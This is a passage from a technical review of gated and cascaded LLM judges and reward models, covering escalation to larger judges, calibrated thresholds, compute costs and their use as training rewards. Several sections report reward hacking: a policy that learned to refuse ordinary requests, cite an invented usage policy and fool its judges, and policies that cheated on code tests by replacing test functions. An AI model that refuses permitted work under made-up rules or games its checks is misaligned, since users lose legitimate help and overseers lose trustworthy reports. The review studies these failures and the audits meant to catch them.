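A gate uses less compute than reflecting on every case, but a developer could instead spend the money on a larger judge, for the uncertain cases or for all of them, or on more preference data to train a small scalar reward model. The small model is the strongest alternative. On the three standard benchmarks, one with 8 billion parameters matches judges that reflect, without writing any text.

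### Escalation to DeepSeek-R1

Xu and colleagues paired their 8B reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Their gate sends DeepSeek-R1 the pairs that look unlike the reward model's training data. The table compares this gate with sending the same number of pairs at random.

| Benchmark | Share escalated | Accuracy, gate | Accuracy, random choice | Time, gate | Time, random choice |
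|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | – | 107 s | – |
| RewardBench | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 156 s | 149 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | – | 1,113 s | – |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | – | 518 s | – |
| RM-Bench | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 632 s | 625 s |
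| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | – | 5,642 s | – |

On RewardBench, escalating the first 2% of cases adds 0.7 points, as much as escalating the last 57%. On RM-Bench, accuracy rises by about three points per 10% of cases escalated, up to 44%, and by about one point per 10% after that. The largest gains are in mathematics (from 59.5% to 83.5%) and code (from 54.2% to 78.3%), the same subjects where written reasoning helps most.

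Escalating pairs at random takes less time than using the gate for the same number of escalations, probably because R1 generates longer responses for the uncertain pairs. The gate is still more accurate for a given amount of time. On RewardBench, it reaches 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random escalation takes 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

These times depend heavily on the R1 service's limit of 200 requests per minute. At that rate, judging all 2,985 RewardBench pairs takes at least 895 seconds, however fast the model is. A developer with a higher limit would wait much less.

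CAMEL's gated judge, a single 14B model, also scores 81.9% on RM-Bench while reflecting on 41% of cases. But CAMEL was trained on more than ten times as many preference pairs, and its first verdicts were already 74.8% accurate. Reflection raised that accuracy by 7.1 points, whereas R1 raised the weaker reward model's score by 13.9 points.

### When judges make the same mistakes

A cascade is a series of judges, usually ordered from least to most compute, in which each judge sends the cases it is unsure about to the next. It can be more accurate than its last judge only if the earlier judges get some cases right that the last one would get wrong. This happened in RewardBench's ordinary chat section, where Xu and colleagues' cascade scored 98.3%, against 95.8% for the reward model alone and 95.5% for R1 alone. The advantage over R1 is about ten pairs.

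Such gains are usually small. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found this with newer judges. It tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider, a 27B open-weight model. Both return only probabilities. The second stage was GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' cheaper ranges. The judges gave 5,003 ratings of items such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria.

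When Jev was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. They repeated the Decider's most confident errors 86.5% of the time. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, and more expensive second-stage models didn't raise that limit. The cascades did save money, though. In the main test, one that started with Jev matched the best LLM judge at less than half the cost on seven of the nine datasets.

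Some of these shared errors may come from disputed labels. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. R1 could help much more in Xu and colleagues' test because it was 20 points more accurate than the reward model on RM-Bench and so had many errors to correct.

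A system can also use several reward models with different strengths instead of a larger judge. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2026) sends each query to just one of them, whereas an ensemble would call them all. The router first learns from preference data how reliable each model is on different queries. During training it uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from the range of plausible estimates for each model and picks the model with the highest draw. A model with little evidence for or against it sometimes gets a high draw, so the router keeps trying it. Wu and Lu report better results than with any single reward model or an ensemble on instruction-following and reasoning benchmarks.

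### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A developer can also choose thresholds that limit how often accepted verdicts disagree with people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for a cascade of judges. The developer picks a maximum disagreement rate α and a maximum probability δ of exceeding that rate because the calibration sample was unrepresentative. If both are 10%, at least nine in ten calibration samples will produce thresholds at which at least 90% of accepted verdicts agree with the human majority.

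1. People label a sample of pairs, 500 in the main experiments. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each.
2. Starting with a strict threshold, the developer counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculates an upper limit for the true error rate. At that limit, a sample with so few errors would have a probability of only δ.
3. If the upper limit is no higher than α, the developer relaxes the threshold and tests again. The first failure ends the process, and the judge uses the last threshold that passed.

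With α and δ at 10%, a threshold that accepts 200 verdicts passes if at most 14 are wrong. The observed error rate here must therefore be at most 7% to guarantee a true error rate of at most 10%. Each judge in the cascade gets its own threshold, and a pair that no judge accepts gets no verdict.

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of chatbot answers, with a target of 85% agreement. The cascade met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data and gave a verdict on 63% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo alone, using a threshold that only just met the target on the calibration sample, succeeded in 54% of splits.

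The savings depend on how the judges measure confidence. Jung and colleagues' method, Simulated Annotators, prompts each judge several times with different examples of human preferences and averages the probabilities. With five prompts, the cascade costs 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one prompt, it costs 0.66 times as much and decides 61% of pairs, almost as many as with five. The other 39% get no verdict, so even this version costs slightly more than GPT-4 per pair decided. But 85% of its verdicts agree with people, compared with 78% for GPT-4.

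The guarantee assumes that the calibration pairs and the later pairs are independent draws from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation, in which the calibration and test answers came from different chatbots, and the target was still met in more than 90% of runs. Larger shifts can break the guarantee. CAMEL's default threshold would easily pass a test for a 5% error limit on RewardBench, but 22.9% of the verdicts it accepts on JudgeBench are wrong. A guarantee for a mixture of cases also does not apply to each kind separately, so the errors could be concentrated in one kind, such as mathematics.

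*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a more lenient test with a single judge. Each correct accepted verdict in the calibration sample subtracts α from a running total, and each wrong one adds 1 − α. A threshold passes if the total is −1 or lower. With α at 10%, a threshold that accepts 200 verdicts can pass with up to 19 errors, compared with 14 under Jung and colleagues' test. The guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can lead to an error rate above the limit.

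SCOPE's error rate can also exceed the guaranteed limit, α, because it uses the largest threshold that passes, even if some smaller ones fail. For example, α might be 50%, and the verdicts on nine pairs, from most to least certain, might be right, right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right and wrong. If each pair in turn is the new case and the other eight are the calibration sample, SCOPE accepts all four wrong verdicts but only three of the five right ones, an error rate of 57%. The problem should be small in large samples where errors become steadily more common as certainty falls. In Badshah and colleagues' tests, the error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% with a limit of 10%.

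A larger judge leaves fewer cases undecided, but many remain. With the same 10% limit, Qwen2.5 7B gave a verdict on 59% of RewardBench and 43% of Chatbot Arena, a set of votes by chatbot users, while Llama 3.1 70B gave one on 94% and 58%. Some cases probably remain undecided because people disagree about them. In Jung and colleagues' study, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on undecided pairs, compared with 90.2% on decided ones.

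Two papers from August 2026 extend these guarantees. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation and abstains only if the second mode is uncertain too. The limit on errors covers both modes together, and the judge decides more cases than it would with one mode. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* handles several candidate answers at once. It produces a shortlist that, with high probability, contains the answer people prefer, then picks one answer if it can certify that choice, and otherwise abstains or escalates.

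### CAMEL, the 70B models and Skywork-Reward-V2

Zhu and colleagues conclude that CAMEL, with 14B parameters, outperforms 70B models. The best 70B scalar model in their comparison, INF-ORM, averages 79.7%, while CAMEL averages 81.1% with its gate and 82.9% when it always reflects. But their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had released seven months earlier. The table adds Skywork-Reward-V2 and the Fast-Slow Thinking RM.

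| Judge | Date | Writes reasoning | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 2024 | Never | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 | 79.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | July 2025 | Never | 90.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 80.6 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 4B | July 2025 | Never | 93.4 | 81.6 | 69.5 | 81.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | July 2025 | Never | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | July 2025 | Never | 96.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 89.7 |
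| CAMEL, 14B | Feb 2026 | Never | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| CAMEL, 14B | Feb 2026 | If unsure | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| CAMEL, 14B | Feb 2026 | Always | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |
| Fast-Slow, 4B | Mar 2026 | If unsure | 90.5 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 81.4 |
| Fast-Slow, 8B | Mar 2026 | Never | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Fast-Slow, 8B | Mar 2026 | If unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |

CAMEL's lead over INF-ORM comes entirely from RM-Bench. With the gate, CAMEL is 2.7 points behind on RewardBench and 1.1 behind on JudgeBench. A 1.7B Skywork model also has a higher average than INF-ORM, a 70B model from 2024, so beating INF-ORM requires neither a large model nor reflection. Skywork's 8B Qwen3 version scores 2.1 points higher than CAMEL with the gate, and about the same as CAMEL when CAMEL reflects on everything.

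The best comparison is between Skywork-V2 and the Fast-Slow models, because both are available on Qwen3 at the same sizes. The 4B versions score about the same. At 8B, the Fast-Slow judge is 1.1 points ahead because of its RM-Bench score, and the gap is about the same if RM-Bench's sections are weighted equally. Given the sampling error on JudgeBench, that difference is too small to show which model is better.

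Reasoning reduces the need for training data. Wu and colleagues trained the Fast-Slow judge on 20,000 preference pairs, and reasoning raised its average from 77.6% to 84.3%. Skywork-V2 reached a similar level with 26 million pairs, 1,300 times as many. A developer could also combine the two approaches by sending a pair to a reasoning judge when the margin between a Skywork model's scores is small, though none of these papers tests that.

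The averages are only roughly comparable because CAMEL's JudgeBench score seems to cover about 620 pairs, while Skywork-V2's covers 350. Scores for the same model also vary between papers. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 61.0% on RM-Bench in Zhu and colleagues' table but 74.5% in Liu, Zeng and colleagues'.

### What the extra preference data added

Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with public preference pairs from more than 40 sources. The first stage produced about a million pairs. Annotators checked a small set using search engines, code execution and other tools, and language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. After each of eight rounds, the team looked for new pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes. In the second stage, they kept or relabelled millions more pairs without human labelling, depending on whether the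 reward models trained so far agreed with the original labels.

A developer who wants a better small model needs good annotators more than tens of millions of pairs. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the starting model. A model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters, in average score across six benchmarks. In a smaller test, filtering new data with language models alone added 0.1 points to the starting model's score, while human filtering added 2.3.

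The Llama 3.1 version's 89.7% average needs more caution. This version appears to be the Skywork model that agreed unusually often with the labels Land and Bikel flagged. The Llama versions also improve by an oddly large 11.7 points on RM-Bench between 3B and 8B, while the Qwen3 versions improve by only 1.0 between 4B and 8B, although all were trained on the same 26 million pairs. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the Llama 8B model scores 76.6% without reasoning, above the 67.5% of OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. Test questions in the training data could explain all of this. The Qwen3 version is a safer comparison, but leaked questions could have raised its score too.

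### Operations and waiting time

A transformer needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. The table applies this to a comparison with 1,000 input tokens. CAMEL writes an average of 505 tokens per case on RM-Bench at the default threshold.

| Judge | Tokens read | Tokens written | Operations (trillions) | Rough time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar | 1,000 | 0 | 16 | 0.1 s |
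| 14B with a gate | 1,000 | 505 | 42 | 7 s |
| 70B scalar | 1,000 | 0 | 140 | 0.5 s |

CAMEL uses less than a third as many operations as a 70B scalar model, and would have to write 4,000 tokens per case to use as many. However, it has the longest waiting time of the three. The times are estimates for A100 processors running at half their peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, with two processors for the 70B model because its weights don't fit on one.

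The rankings differ because reading and writing have different bottlenecks. When a model reads its input, it loads its weights from memory once and applies them to all the tokens in parallel, so arithmetic limits its speed. When it writes, it has to load all its weights again for each token, and the processor's arithmetic units are mostly idle. A 14B model has about 28 gigabytes of weights and an A100 can read about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so each token takes about 14 milliseconds and 505 tokens take seven seconds.

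A busy server can generate tokens for many cases at once, loading the weights once for the whole batch at each step. The total server time then depends more closely on the number of operations, but each case still waits for its own tokens. Operation counts are therefore the better comparison for a developer who labels a dataset overnight, and waiting times are better for one whose training run pauses until the scores arrive.

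Scalar models also have an advantage when a prompt has more than two answers. Suppose a prompt of 200 tokens has eight answers of 400 tokens each. A scalar model scores each answer once and reads 4,800 tokens. A pairwise judge that compares every two answers makes 28 comparisons and reads 28,000 tokens. This takes 77 trillion operations for the 8B scalar model, 672 trillion for the 70B one and about 1,180 trillion for the 14B judge with its gate. In this setting, the 70B model is more efficient than CAMEL by either measure.

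Escalating to a larger judge takes even more compute. In Xu and colleagues' cascade, the 8B model reads each pair in both orders, which takes 32 trillion operations for 1,000 tokens. If R1 writes 1,000 tokens on each of the 44% of RM-Bench pairs it receives, it adds an average of 65 trillion operations per pair. The total of 97 trillion is more than twice CAMEL's for the same accuracy. Hosting R1 also requires memory for all 671 billion parameters.

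Skywork-V2's training compute is only a small disadvantage. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over 26 million pairs of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations for an 8B model. Skywork-V2 uses 26 trillion fewer operations per comparison than CAMEL, so the savings equal the training compute after roughly 48 million comparisons. This estimate excludes the cost of labelling the data, but developers who download the finished model don't pay for labelling or training.

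### A larger judge for every case

Difficult reasoning tasks are the strongest case for using a larger judge. The table shows JudgeBench scores that Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected in July 2025.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 78.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 74.8 |
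| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 70.1 | 67.3 | 82.1 | 73.8 | 73.3 |

At high effort, o3-mini scores more than 20 points higher than the small scalar model in both reasoning and coding, but slightly lower in knowledge. A developer could therefore get most of the larger judge's advantage by sending it only reasoning and coding questions, without measuring uncertainty.

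Larger judges have less of an advantage on broader tests. On RewardBench 2, also in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77.2% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%, compared with 78.2% for the 8B Qwen3 version of Skywork-V2. In Xu and colleagues' results from October 2025, R1 scored slightly below the same Skywork model on RewardBench, at 92.3%, but more than five points above it on RM-Bench, at 88.1%.

Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the 2025 scores understate what a large judge can do now. Rao and Callison-Burch report more recent results, from September and October 2026, but only for cheaper models and for judging one answer at a time. RiceChem contains students' chemistry answers, and HealthBench contains chatbot replies to health questions.

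| Judge | Tested | RiceChem | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | September 2026 | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| Decider | October 2026 | 80.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | September 2026 | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 79.2% | 76.4% |

Jev and the Decider write no text but do about as well here as the LLM judges, which cost at least 16 times as much across the whole study. On the seven other datasets, which mostly ask for ratings on a scale, Jev was never the most accurate when it and the LLM judges chose from the same options, while the Decider beat all three LLM judges on two datasets. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried more expensive models from the same three companies, but they didn't test a flagship such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The results therefore support replacing a cheap LLM judge with a specialised model, but they don't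 show how far ahead the best judges of late 2026 are.

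## Adaptive judges as the reward signal in training

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of answers, but in training the policy changes with every update. It starts to write answers unlike any in the judge's training data, and each update makes the highest-scoring answers more common. A judge error that affects one benchmark pair in a hundred lowers accuracy by one percentage point, but in training the policy can learn to write answers that trigger that error all the time.

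### Similar judges, different policies

*R-Align* (2026) trained the same Qwen3 8B policy separately with two judges, Qwen3 14B and RRM-32B, that perform about equally well on reward-model benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving with Qwen3 14B, but with RRM-32B its average score on general, science, code and instruction-following tasks collapsed.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the same thing in a more controlled experiment. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, and used those judges to train policies, which gpt-oss-120b then scored. The agreement figures in the table are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, multiplied by 100.

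| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold standard | Gold-standard score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, first trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | High |

The judges with the lowest and highest agreement both produced bad policies, while a judge in between produced policies with high scores. But those high scores also came from reward hacking. The Llama 3.1 8B policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note saying the refusal was correct. This fooled the gold-standard judge even after the team rewrote its prompt to warn against it. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which gave the policy 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard,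 slightly above DeepSeek-R1.

A gated judge gives its first verdict without reasoning and reasons only when it reflects, so it combines the two kinds of judge in this experiment. The experiment didn't include a gate, but its results suggest that a policy could learn to exploit either part. Short reflections may also be riskier than long ones. Policies trained with a judge that reasoned for about 43 tokens hacked it more than those trained with one that used 200, and training with a judge that used about 980 tokens led to the highest gold-standard scores.

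Part of the problem is that accuracy counts every error equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some wrong rankings do no harm in training and a few help. It proposes measures that weight errors by their harm. These usually predict training results better than accuracy, though the correlation can still be weak. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that susceptibility to hacking mattered more than RewardBench scores. The policy wrote longer and longer answers when trained with a 7B reward model, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72B one.

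### From pairwise verdicts to an update

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for each answer, but a pairwise judge only compares answers. Xu and colleagues bridge this gap with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a relative of GRPO. For K answers to the same prompt, the advantage of answer i is its reward minus the average reward of the others, which equals the average of its reward differences:

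A_i = r_i − (1/(K − 1)) ∑ r_j = (1/(K − 1)) ∑ (r_i − r_j), summing over all j ≠ i

The second form uses only differences between two answers, which is what a pairwise reward model estimates. Four answers make six pairs. When the gate sends a pair to DeepSeek-R1, its verdict replaces the reward model's estimate with +2 or −2, depending on which answer wins, or with 0 for a tie. A difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% preference for the winning answer.

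Suppose the reward model's estimates for four answers are consistent with scores of 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0. Its estimate for answers 1 and 2 is then 0.6, and the advantage of answer 1 is (0.6 + 0.9 + 1.5) / 3 = 1. If only the pair of answers 1 and 2 goes to DeepSeek-R1, the advantages depend on its verdict as follows:

| | No escalation | R1 prefers answer 2 | R1 finds a tie | R1 prefers answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
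| Answer 1 | +1.00 | +0.13 | +0.80 | +1.47 |
| Answer 2 | +0.20 | +1.07 | +0.40 | −0.27 |
| Answer 3 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Answer 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

A single verdict for answer 2 makes it the most strongly reinforced answer. In the last column, R1's verdict matches the reward model's preference, but the fixed value makes it count as 2 instead of 0.6, so the update makes answer 2 less likely instead of more likely. The choice of 2 therefore matters whenever the reward model's own differences are usually much smaller or larger. Xu and colleagues report no results for other values.

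### Downstream results of uncertainty routing

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 19,456 prompts, with four answers per prompt, and compared escalating the pairs their gate selected with escalating random pairs. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a stronger model prefers the policy's answers to those of a fixed GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures here are adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10.

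| Training | Pairs escalated | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Reward model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Gate | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Gate | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| Gate | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Random | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
| Random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

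At the highest setting, the gate raises the Arena-Hard score by 1.7 points over no escalation and 1.3 over random escalation. The scores have confidence intervals of about two points either way, so neither difference is clear. The gate beats random escalation at all three settings on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which is slightly better evidence than any single comparison. On MT-Bench, it does better than random escalation at two settings and worse at one.

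The paper reports only one training run per setting. Xu and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval evaluation three times, but this doesn't measure how much the result would change if they trained the policy again. The runs with random escalation suggest it could change a lot. Escalating a random 6.4% of pairs to R1 gave a lower Arena-Hard score than escalating none, although R1 is the more accurate judge. Either the variation between runs is about as large as the gate's apparent benefit, or mixing R1's fixed values with the reward model's estimates does some harm. The paper also has no run in which R1 judges every pair, so the most that escalation could add is unknown.

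The gate escalated a much smaller share of pairs in training than on the benchmarks. At a threshold of 1.30, it sent 42.5% of RewardBench pairs to R1 but only 9.0% of pairs from the policy being trained. A developer therefore can't use a benchmark to predict how much compute a gate will use in training.

### Optimisation pressure on the gate

The main theoretical objection to gated judges is that training selects for the errors that the gate misses. When the judge confidently favours a bad answer, that answer keeps its high reward, and the update makes similar answers more likely. Over many updates, the policy should then shift from errors that reflection would catch to errors that don't trigger it.

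The policy can learn to exploit these errors even if they are rare at first. Suppose the judge confidently misjudges 3% of bad answers, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one of 64 bad answers is wrongly rewarded is 1 − 0.97^64, or about 86%. In a GRPO group of eight, the chance is only 22%, but if one bad answer gets a high reward and the other seven get the same low reward, its advantage is +2.65, the maximum for a group of that size, and the next update makes similar answers more likely. In practice, the errors would cluster because answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so the policy might find an exploit quickly on some prompts and never on others.

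The gate would not necessarily catch a larger share of a stronger judge's errors. In Li and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, Jev made 21% of its errors with at least 90% confidence, compared with 41% for GPT-6 and 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The first direct test of this argument gave mixed results. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to avoid harmful answers. The reward was the probability Jev gave that an answer was harmless. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers (11%) and never confidently rejected a harmless one. A policy could therefore gain from Jev's confident errors only by giving harmful answers.

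Lee and colleagues distinguish how much harm Jev confidently passes from what share of all remaining harm that is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful before training and Jev confidently passes ten of them. If training leaves 12 harmful answers and Jev confidently passes four, the share has risen from 10% to 33%, but the amount has fallen from ten to four. They call this concentration. If the amount rises, they call it escape, because the policy is then producing more of the harm that Jev misses.

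The 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward showed concentration. According to the main reference judge, the amount fell in every run, significantly in seven. In the main Llama experiment, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. The share usually rose.

Rounding the reward to 0 or 1 led to escape. Passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points in the two runs, even though the policy did better on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, than it had before training. In 92% of groups, all eight answers got the same rounded reward. In the other groups, the rewards were spread about seven times as widely as they were with probabilities. Rare but very large updates may have caused the escape, although Lee and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. A gated judge that gives the policy only its final choice of A or B also provides a coarse reward, so giving a probability may be safer.

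None of those runs used a second judge. In four other runs, Lee and colleagues tested a gate that sent answers to GPT-4o mini when Jev's confidence was below 93%. The amount of harmful content that was confidently passed rose on Llama and fell on Qwen, but neither change was significant. On medical and mental-health prompts, it rose significantly in both Llama runs according to one reference judge but not the other. The gate also made the Llama policy refuse more harmless requests.

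Reference judges can be wrong too, so two people labelled 200 answers from the end of two runs. They marked only 13% of the apparent confident misses as harmful, so the reference judges had overestimated confident misses by a factor of seven to nine. GPT-4o mini caught none of the ten confirmed cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one each. Sending these cases to a stronger judge would therefore have helped little. But the two annotators didn't agree on any of the ten at first, so these may be borderline cases rather than clear mistakes.

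### Audits, new thresholds and retraining

A developer can't tell from the training record alone whether the policy is exploiting confident errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for automatic checks that accept or reject each answer. If a check accepts the same answers in a world where they are all correct and in a world where some are wrong, the rewards, updates and logs are the same in both, so no analysis of the logs can distinguish the two. A gated judge's record also contains reflections, but only on uncertain cases, so the same reasoning applies to the verdicts that the gate accepts.

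With random audits, the developer sends a small random sample of confident verdicts to reflection, a stronger judge or a person to estimate the error rate among accepted verdicts. This may not stop the policy from exploiting those errors. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested audits on models that had learned to cheat in programming tasks, for example by replacing the test function with their own. A check that took little compute accepted the cheating programs, but the full tests exposed them.

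Let a be the reward for passing the cheap check, b the reward for failing it and c the reward for a program that an audit catches cheating. If the developer audits a share p of the passing programs at random, cheating earns a − p(a − c) on average. This is less than the reward for an honest failure only if

p > (a − b) / (a − c)

In the main experiment, a was 3.5, b was 0.5 and c was −2.5, so audits had to cover more than half of the passing programs to deter cheating. Li, Wang and colleagues audited a third of them. At the end of training, between 46% and 56% of programs were cheating, compared with 53% without audits. Treating a caught program as an ordinary failure (c = b) would require auditing every passing program. The formula is only a rough guide because GRPO compares answers within a group, but it fits these results.

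Targeted audits worked much better with the same penalty and the same 33% budget, though they failed with a 10% budget. The team started with the groups where the fewest programs passed the quick check, because an unnoticed cheat gets the largest advantage there, and audited every passing program in a group before moving on to the next. At 33%, cheating fell to almost zero within about ten steps, and the team used only about half as many audits because fewer programs passed once the cheating stopped.

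Random audits can deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. In a second environment, the team audited 28% of passing answers at random and increased the penalty to make up for the answers it didn't audit. Cheating almost disappeared, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with targeted audits, probably because rare, very large penalties made the updates noisy.

These results may not apply directly to LLM judges, because the full tests were reliable, whereas a second judge may share the first one's mistakes. Training also started when about a quarter of the programs were already cheating, so a developer who audits from the beginning might need fewer audits to stop a rare exploit from spreading.

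The developer can also periodically label a sample of the current policy's answers and reset the threshold to keep errors among accepted verdicts below a limit. If the errors are very confident, the threshold may have to be so high that many answers go to the second judge. When Lee and colleagues raised Jev's threshold from 93% to 99%, the share of harmful answers it confidently passed fell from 11% to 2%, but 63% of all answers went to the second judge. Wu and Lu's router needs no new labels, because it updates its choice of reward model using the rewards it observes during training. It can adapt as the policy produces new kinds of answers, but those rewards come from the same reward models, so it can't detect an error they all share.

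Xu and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model on the pairs it escalates. This would make unfamiliar answers familiar to the model, but the escalated pairs leave out every confident error, so the retraining data would also need some audited cases. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) give another reason for caution in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*. They retrained a small model that answers mathematics questions on cases where a verifier had rejected its answer and a stronger model had replaced it. The small model got worse with every stronger model they tried as the teacher. The verifier's estimate of the share of wrong answers reaching users stayed at about 3%, while the true share ranged from 14% to 32%. However, they used one training run per setting and retrained the answering model instead of the judge, so retraining a judge could work better.

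Uncertainty can also be used to limit how much training changes the policy. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, train ten identical reward models and penalise the policy more for changing its behaviour where the models' scores disagree. In a simulated choice between three options, this cut the chance that training made the policy worse from 39% to 0.15%. The method needs no second judge, but like a gate, it offers no protection where all the models are confidently wrong.

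### Calibrated Decision Rewards

A gate could rely on a judge's probabilities during training if they stayed accurate as the policy changed. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tests whether they do. The judge is a 26-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions with probabilities and no text. It reads a mathematics problem and a solution, and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor average this probability over both orders of the options, then adjust it with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions from other models. They use the adjusted probability as the reward, without a gate.

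Each run trained Qwen3 1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps on 5,584 problems, and only the reward differed between runs. The trained models were tested on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge was as useful a reward as the answer key, although it never saw the correct answers. A random reward helped less, so the gain didn't come from training alone. But the results don't show that calibration was responsible. The calibrated judge had about half the ordinary judge's calibration error on the policy's own answers (0.074 against 0.141), but the policy trained with it was 1.3 points more accurate, a difference that could be chance. In 57% of groups, all eight answers were right or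 all eight were wrong, so a better judge could add little. Each result comes from one training run.

The probabilities were less accurate on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy on the 1,758 problems that the original model usually failed. The judge gave solutions to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key, though this gap could also be due to chance.

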